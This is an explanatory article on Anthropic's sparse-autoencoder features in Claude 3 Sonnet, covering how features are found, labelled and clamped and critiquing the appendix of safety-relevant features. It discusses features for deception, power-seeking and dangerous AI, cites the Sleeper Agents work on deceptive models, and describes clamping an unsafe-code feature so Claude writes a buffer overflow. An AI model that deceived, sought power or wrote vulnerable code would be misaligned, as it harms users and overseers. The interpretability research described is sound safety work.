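# Bias, hate, scam and harm features in Anthropic's Claude models

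## How Anthropic finds and labels features inside Claude

Claude is a family of large language models built by the American company Anthropic. A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. It learns the rules for doing this from an enormous quantity of text, and those rules are spread across many numerical weights that no one can read directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the network turns input into output, by breaking the network into parts small enough to understand.

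In May 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team applied one such method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model released that March, and extracted millions of "features" from it (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that is active on a small share of texts and often matches a concept a person can name. One feature is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another on bugs in computer code. Others are active on racist slurs, scam emails or discussion of biological weapons, and Anthropic published a list of these with an identification number and short description for each. How useful an entry is depends a good deal on where its number and description came from.

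### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds its own result to it. Part of each layer consists of neurons, which take a weighted sum of their inputs and output one number. Neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts, because a researcher could detect insults by watching a single neuron if it were active only on insults.

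Neurons that respond to only one kind of input are rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of the Claude 3 Sonnet study, describes a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. In an older image-recognition network, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A high reading on one of them could have several unrelated explanations.

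The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot use a separate neuron for each. Instead, each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons, and the directions overlap a little. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours represented in two dimensions. Suppose we draw the colours on a sheet of paper as three arrows of length 1, 120 degrees apart. We add the arrows for the colours that are present, then read off each colour by measuring how far the sum lies along its arrow. If only red is present, the reading is 1 for red and −0.5 for the other two, and setting negative numbers to zero gives the right answer. If red and green are both present, each reads as half its true strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading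 is zero.

A neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, as long as few of those features are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an Anthropic paper, studied this in tiny networks that had to fit, for example, five features into two dimensions, and varied how rarely each feature occurred. It found that superposition arises in ordinary training when the useful features are sparse, meaning that any one input contains only a few of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing dimensions. Slurs, scam letters and bomb-making instructions make up a small part of ordinary text, so on this account they are unlikely to have dedicated neurons.

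Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model whose neurons each respond to only one thing, by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but gave up. They explain why with an example in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among three options the rest of the time, so its average error (cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the error is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two situations, even though nothing in this example is in superposition.

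The method rests on the hypotheses that concepts correspond to directions and that there are more of these directions than dimensions, which is called superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which describes work on the same method outside Anthropic, calls superposition one hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. Templeton and colleagues find the theory useful in practice, but they say it has had little testing and think it plausible that some concepts occupy shapes more complicated than a single direction.

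### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are overlapping directions in the model's activity, finding them means recovering those directions from the activity. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning, and the full set of features learned from one model in one training run is a dictionary. Anthropic learns the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a separate two-layer network that takes in the activity at one point in the model and is trained to rebuild it from a few active features at a time.

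Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful dictionary learning algorithms for two reasons. It can be trained on billions of examples, and it is about as simple as the language model's own layers. A more powerful algorithm might find features that are mathematically present in the model's activity but that the model cannot use.

The procedure starts with a vector $\mathbf{x}$, the residual stream at one token, which has $D$ numbers in it. Anthropic first multiplies all such vectors by one constant so that their average squared length is $D$. The first layer, the encoder, then computes an activation for each of the $F$ features, where $F$ is much larger than $D$:

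$$a_i = \max(0,\ \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + t_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, which has its own encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and offset $t_i$. A rule known as ReLU takes the larger of zero and the sum, so a feature with a negative sum gets an activation of zero, meaning it is off. In practice, nearly all features are off.

The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the vector. Each feature has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the residual stream, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ adds up those directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

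$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the training vectors:

$$\text{loss} = |\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(a_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + a_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + a_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of all features and so encourages the autoencoder to use few of them. The penalty multiplies each activation by $|\mathbf{d}_i|$, the length of the feature's direction. Without this factor, the autoencoder could make the penalty tiny without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. The "activation"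 that Anthropic reports for a feature is the product $a_i|\mathbf{d}_i|$, which is the activation the feature would have if its direction were scaled to length 1.

$\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Anthropic set it to 5 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which described the training recipe a month before the Claude 3 Sonnet study, states that the penalty starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first 5% of training.

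Here is a small example with invented numbers and labels. Suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions and its value at one word in a begging letter is $\mathbf{x} = (2.0,\ 3.1,\ 0.9)$. The dictionary has three features, the constant vector $\mathbf{b}$ is zero, and every direction has length 1.

| Invented feature | Encoder's sum | Activation after ReLU | Direction | Contribution to the rebuilt vector |
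|---|---|---|---|---|
| request for money | 3.0 | 3.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1.8, 2.4, 0) |
| urgency | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| cookery | −1.1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The contributions add up to $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (1.8,\ 3.0,\ 0.8)$, which differs from the original by $(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$, for a squared error of 0.06. With $\lambda$ set to 0.5 to suit this small example, the penalty is 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 2, and the loss is 2.06. Switching on the cookery feature at 0.2 would correct the first coordinate and cut the error to 0.02, but it would raise the penalty to 2.1 and the loss to 2.12. The cookery feature therefore stays off, which is the right result for a begging letter.

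The example also shows a known defect of the method. Without the penalty, the best fit from the first two directions would have activations of about 3.17 and 1.06. The penalty lowers both. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it significantly harms their dictionaries.

The autoencoder never receives a list of concepts to look for, such as hate, fraud or weapons, and its training loss does not depend on what the model goes on to write. If a dictionary contains a direction for scam emails, that is because the direction helped to reconstruct the model's activity with few active features.

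### The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues had worked on a model with a single layer and 512 neurons, and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic trained three far larger dictionaries. (The table's last column is arithmetic from the two before it.)

| Short name | Features | Share dead | Live features, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
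| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Nearly two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary are dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported under 1% dead features with its new recipe, but it had tested that recipe only on dictionaries of up to a few million features, so the higher share of dead features seems to result from the larger size.

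In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features are active on an average token. In the largest dictionary, that is about one feature in 100,000. The reconstructions account for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to about a third of the activity at that point in the model is missing from the dictionary. Nobody knows how much of the missing part concerns any given topic.

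All three dictionaries cover the residual stream halfway through the model. Templeton and colleagues chose it partly because it is smaller than the layers of neurons and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because it sums the output of all earlier layers, which brings together concepts that the model spreads across several layers. They chose the middle because they expected to find abstract concepts there. A dictionary of one layer cannot trace how features in successive layers act on each other, so Anthropic later built a different kind, the cross-layer transcoder, and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

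To check whether the autoencoder had merely rediscovered individual neurons, Anthropic compared a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

Anthropic trained the dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet's activity as it read text similar to part of its pretraining data, the general collection from which a model first learns language. That text contained no images and no conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format in which people use Claude. The model was the finished commercial product, already trained to refuse harmful requests, but the dictionaries were not trained on its activity while it responded to requests in that format. Templeton and colleagues list this as a superficial limitation, and they are somewhat reassured that many features are also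 active on relevant images. I think the gap deserves more weight for features that concern harm, because a news story about fraud differs from a user's request for help with fraud, and the dictionaries learned only from text like the news story.

Dictionaries also tend to miss rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues compared how often words for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occur in text with whether a dictionary has features for them. The chance of finding a feature passes 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. They did not run this test on harmful content, but there is no obvious reason why an obscure poison would be more likely to have a feature than an obscure element. A model can still know a concept that the dictionary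 misses. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, although the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A model can also identify a specific thing by combining several broader features.

Each feature has an ID made of its dictionary's short name and its number within that dictionary. For example, 34M/15460472 is feature number 15,460,472 in the dictionary of 34 million, and it is active on scam emails. The number doesn't indicate what the feature represents. The three dictionaries come from separate training runs, so 1M/5 and 34M/5 are unrelated, but the same concept may appear in all three. Larger dictionaries often divide a concept into more specific features, which is called feature splitting. A single San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary, for instance, corresponds to two in the 4M and eleven in the 34M. The number of features on a topic therefore depends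 as much on the size of the dictionary as on the model.

### From activating contexts to a label

Each feature the autoencoder finds is a direction with no label. To label it, Anthropic runs a large body of text through the model and records how active the feature is at every token. The passages where it is active are called its activating contexts. The published examples come from the twenty passages with the strongest activation. Anthropic also randomly samples passages from evenly spaced bands of activation between zero and the maximum, and readers can browse these in the online version.

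The passages come from Common Crawl and the Pile (with its collection of books removed), two public datasets widely used in research. Templeton and colleagues specify this in an appendix, but their main text uses the term "SAE dataset", which readers could easily mistake for the autoencoder's training data. The public datasets contain no Human/Assistant conversations, and the authors warn that the examples may therefore poorly represent features related to that format. Anthropic selected the image examples by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons.

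A person can label a feature by reading twenty passages that activate it and writing down what they share, but people can't do this for millions of features. Anthropic therefore uses a language model for most of this work, an approach called automated interpretability. A Claude model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of what the feature responds to. To test the description, the model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on passages it didn't see in the first step. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the description. In the published list of safety-relevant features, Claude wrote most of the labels and people wrote the rest.

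Templeton and colleagues compare such a label to a variable name, which a programmer gives a stored value to remember what it is for. A program runs the same even if a variable name is misleading, and the label likewise plays no part in the dictionary or the model. Labels for the same feature can also vary. The paper calls feature 34M/15460472 the "scam email feature" in its body and "Contents of scam/spam emails" in its appendix, although plenty of spam is honest advertising. A label based on a feature's strongest activations describes only those activations. Weaker ones are far more common for many features, and may be more loosely connected to the same theme.

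Two properties describe how well a label fits. Specificity is how often the labelled concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the labelled concept is present. For example, a feature active only on scam emails in which a supposed prince asks for help moving a fortune abroad would have high specificity as a "scam email" feature, because every text that activates it is a scam. It would have low sensitivity, because it would miss other scams, such as fake parcel notices and forged bank messages. Activating contexts can only be used to measure specificity, because they don't include the scams the feature missed. Measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of texts that contain the concept, which is hard to assemble for anything abstract, and Templeton and colleagues largely left that measurement to future work.

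### Clamping

To test whether the model uses a feature, Anthropic clamps it, holding its activation at a chosen value while the model runs, and compares the output with what the model writes without clamping. This test is needed because the contexts that activate a feature don't show whether it has any effect. A feature could track scam emails perfectly without affecting the model's later computation.

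At each token, the procedure splits the residual stream into the part that the dictionary rebuilds and the part that it misses:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \text{error}(\mathbf{x})$$

It then recomputes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ with one feature set to the chosen value and all the others as they were, adds the error back unchanged, and passes the sum on to the remaining layers. This happens at every token, those of the user's prompt included. Since only one term in the sum has moved, the whole operation comes down to adding a multiple of one direction. If the feature's present activation is $a$, its clamped value is $c$ and its direction (at length 1) is $\mathbf{d}$, the new vector is

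$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - a)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Keeping the error matters because it contains up to a third of the variance. If Anthropic discarded it, the model would run on a degraded copy of its own activity, and no one could tell whether a change in its answers came from the feature or from the degradation. But keeping the error also means that clamping a scam feature to zero does not delete the concept, because whatever the model represents about scams in the error or in neighbouring features remains.

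Anthropic states the clamped value as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation over the dictionary's training data, so "clamped to 5×" means set to five times that maximum. Templeton and colleagues mostly tried values between −10 and 10. They report that they usually had to go outside the observed range to get interesting results, and suspect that this is because related features normally become active together, whereas clamping changes only one. At extremes such as 100×, the model breaks down and may repeat a single token forever. Negative values, which the encoder can never produce, push the model's activity in the opposite direction.

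In the invented example, suppose the highest observed activation of the "request for money" feature is 4. Clamping the feature to 5× that value sets it to 20. The vector $(2.0,\ 3.1,\ 0.9)$ becomes $(12.2,\ 16.7,\ 0.9)$, which is more than five times as long and points almost entirely along the feature's direction. If the model then writes a begging letter, the direction clearly has something to do with begging letters, but this doesn't show whether the feature has much influence at its usual strength.

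An experiment on a smaller model suggests that feature directions also matter at ordinary strengths. In work that Anthropic reported in April 2024, Jack Lindsey took a four-layer transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) and either removed or doubled features that were active on a text, which changes the model far more gently than a typical clamp. He compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from other disturbances of the same size, and the feature directions generally had more influence. Lindsey called the results preliminary, and the model was much smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet.

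## The published list of safety-relevant features and how it was chosen

Templeton and colleagues list 90 features of Claude 3 Sonnet in an appendix titled "More safety-relevant features". They count a feature as safety-relevant if it is plausibly connected to a way an AI system could cause harm. This test is loose, and the entries range from nerve agents to ghosts. Each entry has a feature ID and a one- or two-line label, and appears under one of eleven headings. The table gives the number of entries under each heading, the dictionaries they come from and one example label.

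| Heading | Entries | From 1M | From 34M | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | 14 | 1 | 13 | Discussion of unrealistic beauty standards (1M/475061) |
| Software exploits and vulnerabilities | 3 | 2 | 1 | Descriptions of phishing or spoofing attacks (1M/947328) |
| Toxicity, hate, and abuse | 6 | 0 | 6 | Racist claims about crime (34M/13890342) |
| Power-seeking behavior | 7 | 5 | 2 | Villainous plots to take over the world (1M/520752) |
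| Dangers of artificial intelligence | 11 | 0 | 11 | Discussion of AI models inventing their own language (34M/15690992) |
| Dangerous or criminal behavior | 11 | 4 | 7 | Descriptions of people planning terrorist attacks (1M/411804) |
| Weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risks | 14 | 2 | 12 | Enrichment and other steps involved in building a nuclear weapon (1M/499914) |
| Deception and social manipulation | 10 | 1 | 9 | Getting close to someone for some ulterior motive (34M/25694321) |
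| Situational awareness | 5 | 5 | 0 | Spying or monitoring someone without their knowledge (1M/858124) |
| Representations of self | 6 | 0 | 6 | Descriptions of incorporeal spirits or ghosts (34M/32218880) |
| Politics | 3 | 2 | 1 | Criticism of left-wing politics / Democrats (1M/461441) |
| Total | 90 | 22 | 68 | |

The 90 listed features are a tiny fraction of those in the dictionaries. The list includes 68 of the roughly 12 million live features in the 34M dictionary, or about one in 175,000. Reviewing every live feature in that dictionary for one minute each would take a person about 23 years without a break. The other 22 come from the 1M dictionary, which has about a million features, so the list draws on it almost four times as heavily for its size. None come from the 4M dictionary. The authors give no reason for this, although elsewhere in the paper they use that dictionary for features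 of famous people such as Abraham Lincoln and Amelia Earhart.

Entries under the same heading mostly come from the same dictionary. All five entries on situational awareness come from the 1M dictionary, and all eleven on the dangers of AI come from the 34M. But the 1M dictionary also has a feature for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity (1M/504281), which appears in the main text in a table of features that are active when a user asks Claude about itself. The appendix leaves it out. The split probably reflects which dictionary someone happened to search for each topic, and it is weak evidence of what either dictionary contains.

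The list covers fewer than 90 distinct concepts. Six of the fourteen entries on weapons of mass destruction mention biological weapons in their labels, and two more (34M/16424715 and 34M/13801823) have nearly identical labels about modifying viruses to spread more easily or do more harm. This may be feature splitting, or the labels may be too vague to show how the features differ.

The appendix also omits eight of the sixteen features that the authors discuss by ID in the main text's sections on code, bias, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), deception and crime. The missing ones include the features for unsafe code, awareness of gender bias and secrecy, all three of which the authors use in clamping experiments.

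### How the authors searched

Nobody could read through millions of features, so the researchers wrote prompts and looked at which features became active. Their main method was to run a single prompt about the concept of interest through the model, pick a token, and read the labels of the features that activated most strongly on it. Few features are active on any one token, so this left only a short list to read.

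For example, the strongest feature on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge" is the one for the bridge itself. The next four are for the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

Searching for features with a single prompt works well when the prompt names the concept. But the most strongly active features often concern punctuation, syntax or particular words, and strong activation is a poor guide to importance. For example, Claude completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with Sacramento. To measure each active feature's importance, the researchers set it to zero at one token at a time and recorded how much this changed the model's likelihood of answering Sacramento rather than Albany. Features for California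 and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five most important, but ranked only 97th and 70th by activation.

The researchers used sets of prompts to filter out irrelevant features. They kept the features that were active on every prompt about a concept, and often discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts about something else. A Claude 3 model wrote some of the prompts, such as a batch of examples of AIs pretending to be good. Contrasting prompts mattered most for images, because some features are active on almost any picture. After the researchers discarded the features that were active on an image of Taylor Swift, the top features for an image of the Golden Gate Bridge all concerned the bridge, San Francisco or landmarks.

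This filter favours broad features. If the set of scam emails includes a fake parcel notice and a letter from a supposed prince, the filter rejects a feature for parcel scams alone, because that feature is inactive on the prince's letter. Contrasting prompts can also exclude useful features. If they include an honest charity appeal, they rule out any feature for requests for money, even if the model uses it to recognise scams.

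A third approach is to start from a known feature and look at its nearest neighbours, the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and one for the Isle of Skye is further still.

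A feature's neighbours can include features that nobody would have thought to write a prompt for. But the method needs a known feature to start from, so it can't help with a topic on which every earlier search failed. It can also turn up features on other subjects. The neighbours of an immunology feature included diseases and vaccines but also, farther away, a cluster on legal and social immunity.

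The authors used attribution to rank features by an estimate of how much each one pushed the model towards one next word rather than another. In the Kobe Bryant example, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten that mattered most when set to zero, compared with three of the ten most active features. Over the two prompts that the authors analysed in full, the effect of setting a feature to zero had a correlation of about 0.8 with attribution and about 0.12 with activation. They also found the general harm feature through attribution, when they looked for what made Claude refuse a request.

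The method requires a choice between specific next words, so it suits a refusal that depends on one word much better than, for example, a manipulative tone that builds up over several paragraphs. "Scaling Monosemanticity" calls its Kobe Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison words, the ranking surfaced features broadly related to trivia questions or places. For some other prompts, it surfaced mainly features of the input or the output, and the paper suggests that most of the relevant computation happened before or after the one layer studied.

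For the unsafe code feature only, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish secure code from vulnerable code based on feature activity.

The researchers used labels written by Claude to judge at a glance what a feature represented, so they could easily overlook a feature with a vague or wrong label, even if it tracked some kind of harm well. The paper credits eight people with finding the safety-relevant features, but the appendix doesn't record which method they used to find each one.

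### What the authors chose to show

The main text gives a milder picture than the appendix. The researchers found many features for racism, sexism, hatred and slurs, but saw no need to print the texts that activate these most strongly in the main paper because they are so offensive. The main text concentrates instead on a feature for awareness of gender bias in professions. It describes the general harm feature in a sentence but doesn't link to its activating contexts, which it calls "rather unpleasant". These decisions are defensible, but they leave readers with the least help in assessing the features with the most serious labels.

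For the features that appear in the main text, Templeton and colleagues print a handful of excerpts, usually five, selected from the twenty with the strongest activations. This selection can hide subtler examples. In a footnote on the hateful features, they note that racist screeds often top the ranking, but weaker activations sometimes correspond to subtler discrimination. Those weaker activations would matter a great deal to anyone building a detector for biased text, because few users begin with overtly hateful text.

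The appendix doesn't mark which labels Claude wrote and which people wrote. The main text sometimes describes a feature differently from its appendix label, as with the scam email feature. For example, the main text describes 34M/25499719 as a feature related to the production of biological weapons, but its appendix label is "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". A feature that matches the appendix label could be active on any newspaper article about bioterrorism.

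### Entries in odd places

The entries under "Deception and social manipulation" include a feature for text that expresses an opinion, argument or stance (34M/12576250), which would cover most newspaper columns, and one for empathy, or relating to someone else's experience (34M/19922975). The authors don't explain the opinion feature. In the main text, they present the empathy feature as a sycophancy feature, active when one person answers another with some version of "me too". The appendix has no heading for sycophancy, so the feature seems to have been placed under the nearest available one. A feature for sarcastic praise, from the same part of the main text, is listed under "Bias and misinformation".

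The heading "Situational awareness" is also puzzling. In AI safety, the term usually means a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested, but none of the five labels under this heading mentions AI. They describe spying on people, gathering information in secret, suddenly feeling uneasy, catching a hidden meaning and realising that a situation is different from what one thought.

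The appendix lists a ghost feature under "Representations of self", probably because it turned up in a search for features that are active when Claude is asked about itself. The main text describes one such search, in which the researchers asked Claude questions such as "How do you feel?" and discarded the features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, for ghosts and souls, and for being trapped inside something. That search used the 1M dictionary and the appendix's ghost feature comes from the 34M dictionary, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, some headings name the topic the researchers were searching for, and the features listed under them may be active on texts about something else.

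The strangest placement is 1M/954062, the first entry under "Power-seeking behavior". Its label covers drug-related harm, credit card theft and the sexual exploitation of minors, which have little to do with seeking power. The entry would fit well in the group directly above, "Toxicity, hate, and abuse", so the heading could be one row too high by mistake.

In the paper's May 2026 PDF edition, a page break separates the heading from the entry. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post by a researcher whose own team had trained sparse autoencoders, reproduces all the 1M entries from the earlier web version. 1M/954062 has the same position there, immediately after phishing and immediately before traps and surprise attacks. But the post omits the headings, so it doesn't show which group the entry belongs to. If the entry belongs to the group above, toxicity has seven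 entries and power-seeking has six.

The entry also looks a lot like the general harm feature, which the authors say is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. They may be the same feature, in which case the appendix gives the ID of the one feature whose examples the authors decided not to link to in the main text.

For these reasons, the headings are unsuitable for counting features by type. A count of ten deception features and seven power-seeking features in Claude 3 Sonnet would include features for empathy and credit card theft.

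### What such a list can show

Claude 3 Sonnet's activity contains directions that are strongly active on slurs, on bomb-making and on phishing. One good example is enough to prove that such features exist, and the appendix gives dozens. Claims about how common these features are, or how reliably researchers can find and use them, require numbers that the paper doesn't give.

The paper doesn't say which topics the researchers searched for without success, or how many candidate features they examined and rejected. The appendix has no entry for blackmail. The dictionaries may have no such feature, a search may have missed it, or nobody may have looked for it.

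Failed clamping trials are also missing. The authors report that safety-relevant features influence Claude's output in ways that fit their labels, but they publish no individual result for most of the 90 entries. They compared clamping with an alternative technique on seven cases in which clamping had already worked. The alternative takes the model's average activity on one or two examples of a concept, subtracts its average activity on contrasting examples, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activity. It worked about as well as clamping in two cases, and the authors could not get useful results from it in the other five.

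Because of how the comparison was set up, clamping could do no worse than tie. The result doesn't show how often clamping fails, or how often the alternative succeeds where clamping doesn't. The authors say that the alternative may do as well or better with more examples, and that they expect features to be useful mainly for revealing concepts that researchers would not have thought to specify.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a major concern about coverage, the chance that a dictionary contains a given important feature at all. Anthropic reports specificity for a few features, which is a different measure. As a rough check on coverage, the post looks for a counterpart among the 34M entries for each of the 22 entries from the 1M dictionary, and finds one for only seven. It concludes that sparse autoencoders don't find a consistent set of features, so whether they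 find an important one might depend on the random numbers used to start training.

In the comments, a reader objected that the list was never meant to be complete. The reader was 80% confident that, with access to Anthropic's tools, they could find 34M counterparts for at least some of the fifteen features. The author agreed that this was plausible but asked how Anthropic had found the features, since such neatly matched pairs didn't look like the result of random checking.

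The reader's objection is strong. The main text contains several safety-relevant features that the appendix omits, so a feature's absence from the appendix is weak evidence that the dictionary lacks it. The pairing is also subjective. The author matches people planning terrorist attacks with bomb-making but finds no match for phishing, although the list has a 34M feature for scam emails. The figure of seven out of 22 mostly measures what Anthropic chose to publish. The original worry remains unanswered, and answering it would require a proper test of coverage.

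Templeton and colleagues could have run such a test, since they ran one on harmless subjects. They gave the model a prompt naming each concept on a fixed list, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. The 60% figure for London boroughs came from this test. The same procedure would give a percentage for a fixed list of 200 toxic chemicals or extremist groups. The list would need to be written before looking at the features, which is the reverse of the order used in the safety appendix.

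In their introduction, Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the "mere existence" of these features, and point out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They don't find the features surprising, because Claude's training text included many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, and representing what such stories are about helps a model predict them. Researchers also already knew that a model can behave badly if its safety training is inadequate or a user finds a way around it. Templeton and colleagues therefore think the features' existence shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous the models are. They are interested instead in researchers' ability to find such features in a large model and intervene on them.

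A feature for something harmful can have a harmless use. The authors suggest that Claude might use a feature for dangerous AI when explaining that Anthropic trained it to be harmless. A feature for slurs would similarly help a model recognise one and decline to repeat it.

They also saw two ways they could be wrong. Another dictionary might group the same fine-grained concepts differently, which might change some of the results. A feature might also affect the model's output in ways that its activating contexts don't suggest. They had seen no evidence of either problem, but described their work on these features as "extremely nascent".

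The authors say they have not shown that any feature is useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. They would first need to know when the features are active, for example whether they are active while a user is trying to get around Claude's safety training. They hope to investigate, for example, whether suppressing some features and activating others provides high assurance that Claude won't give helpful advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A list of features that researchers happened to find can't provide that assurance, because Claude might produce the same advice using features they didn't find.

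## Unsafe code, code error and backdoor features

The features that Templeton and colleagues call safety-relevant include three related to computer code. The unsafe code feature (1M/570621) is active on security vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The code error feature (1M/1013764) is active on bugs and exceptions (errors that interrupt a running program). The backdoor feature (34M/1385669) is active on discussions of backdoors, hidden ways to bypass a program's normal access checks. Only the backdoor feature appears in the appendix, but the code error feature has the most published tests.

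### The classifier search

The researchers found most features by reading the labels of those active on a prompt. That would probably work badly for vulnerable code, because a flawed program and its corrected version may differ by only a couple of characters. Both would activate features such as those for the programming language and for handling text, and the one feature that distinguishes them could be far down the list of active features.

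For the unsafe code feature, the researchers instead used a small set of secure and vulnerable code examples, which they adapted from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Anthropic paper on models trained to deceive. They then fitted a linear classifier, which computes a score for each example from the activations of the features:

$$\text{score} = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_Fa_F + c$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $w_i$ is a weight and $c$ is a constant. If the score is above zero, the classifier predicts that the code is vulnerable. Fitting the classifier means choosing the weights that make its predictions best match the known answers. A feature that is equally active on secure and vulnerable code doesn't help distinguish them. A feature with a large positive weight is a candidate unsafe code feature.

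This method can pick out a feature by coincidence. Suppose there were 20 examples, ten secure and ten vulnerable, and each feature were on or off at random for each one. A particular feature would have a 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, chance of being on for exactly the ten vulnerable examples. The 1M dictionary has exactly that many features, so we would expect one perfect match by chance. Real features are off most of the time and their activity isn't random, so the true odds are different, but a small dataset can't rule out coincidence by itself. Templeton and colleagues don't report how many examples they used or how accurate the classifier was.

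The better evidence for 1M/570621 therefore comes from outside the dataset. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that its security vulnerability feature, apparently this one, responds both to flaws in actual code and to abstract discussion of such flaws. The paper finds this encouraging because a feature learned from text that only discusses a danger might also detect specific instances of it.

The feature is active on both vulnerabilities and explanations of them, which limits its use as an alarm. It might activate when Claude writes dangerous code or when Claude warns a user that their code is dangerous, and the activation alone doesn't show which of these happened.

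### Thirteen bytes for a fourteen-byte string

The researchers tested whether the unsafe code feature affects what Claude writes by clamping it to 5× its maximum and having Claude write a short C program. The program copies "Hello, World!" into newly allocated memory and prints it.

C marks the end of a string with a byte whose value is zero, so "Hello, World!" has 13 characters but takes up 14 bytes. The function `strlen` doesn't count the final zero. To reserve enough memory for a copy, a programmer therefore has to write `malloc(strlen(str1) + 1)`, which Claude does by default.

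With the feature clamped, Claude writes `malloc(strlen(str1))`, which reserves 13 bytes. The next line copies 14 bytes, so the last one lands just past the end of the reserved memory, causing a buffer overflow, a common kind of vulnerability. Claude also leaves out the line `free(dest)`, which would have released the memory after use.

Neither flaw would do much harm in this program. Memory allocators usually round requests up, so the extra byte would probably land in unused space, and the operating system recovers all the memory when the program ends a moment later. The text is also fixed, so an attacker has nothing to manipulate. The same mistakes could be serious in a server that runs for months and copies text from untrusted users.

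The example supports the label "unsafe code", but it would also support others, such as "careless programming". A feature for carelessness would probably also produce a missing `+ 1` and a forgotten `free`. The clamped program also omits the line break after the printed text, which has nothing to do with security. To separate the two labels, the researchers could have clamped the feature while Claude wrote code in which the likely mistakes were harmless, such as a function that averages a list of temperatures. If the averages came out wrong, the label "unsafe code" would be too narrow.

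### Narrowing down the code error label

Templeton and colleagues tested the code error feature. They started with a Python function that is supposed to add two numbers called `left` and `right`, but whose last line misspells `right` as `rihgt`. The feature is active almost continuously once the misspelt name appears. This fits several labels, including "Python", "spelling mistake" and "bug", so they tried other texts.

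| Text | What is wrong with it | Feature active? |
|---|---|---|
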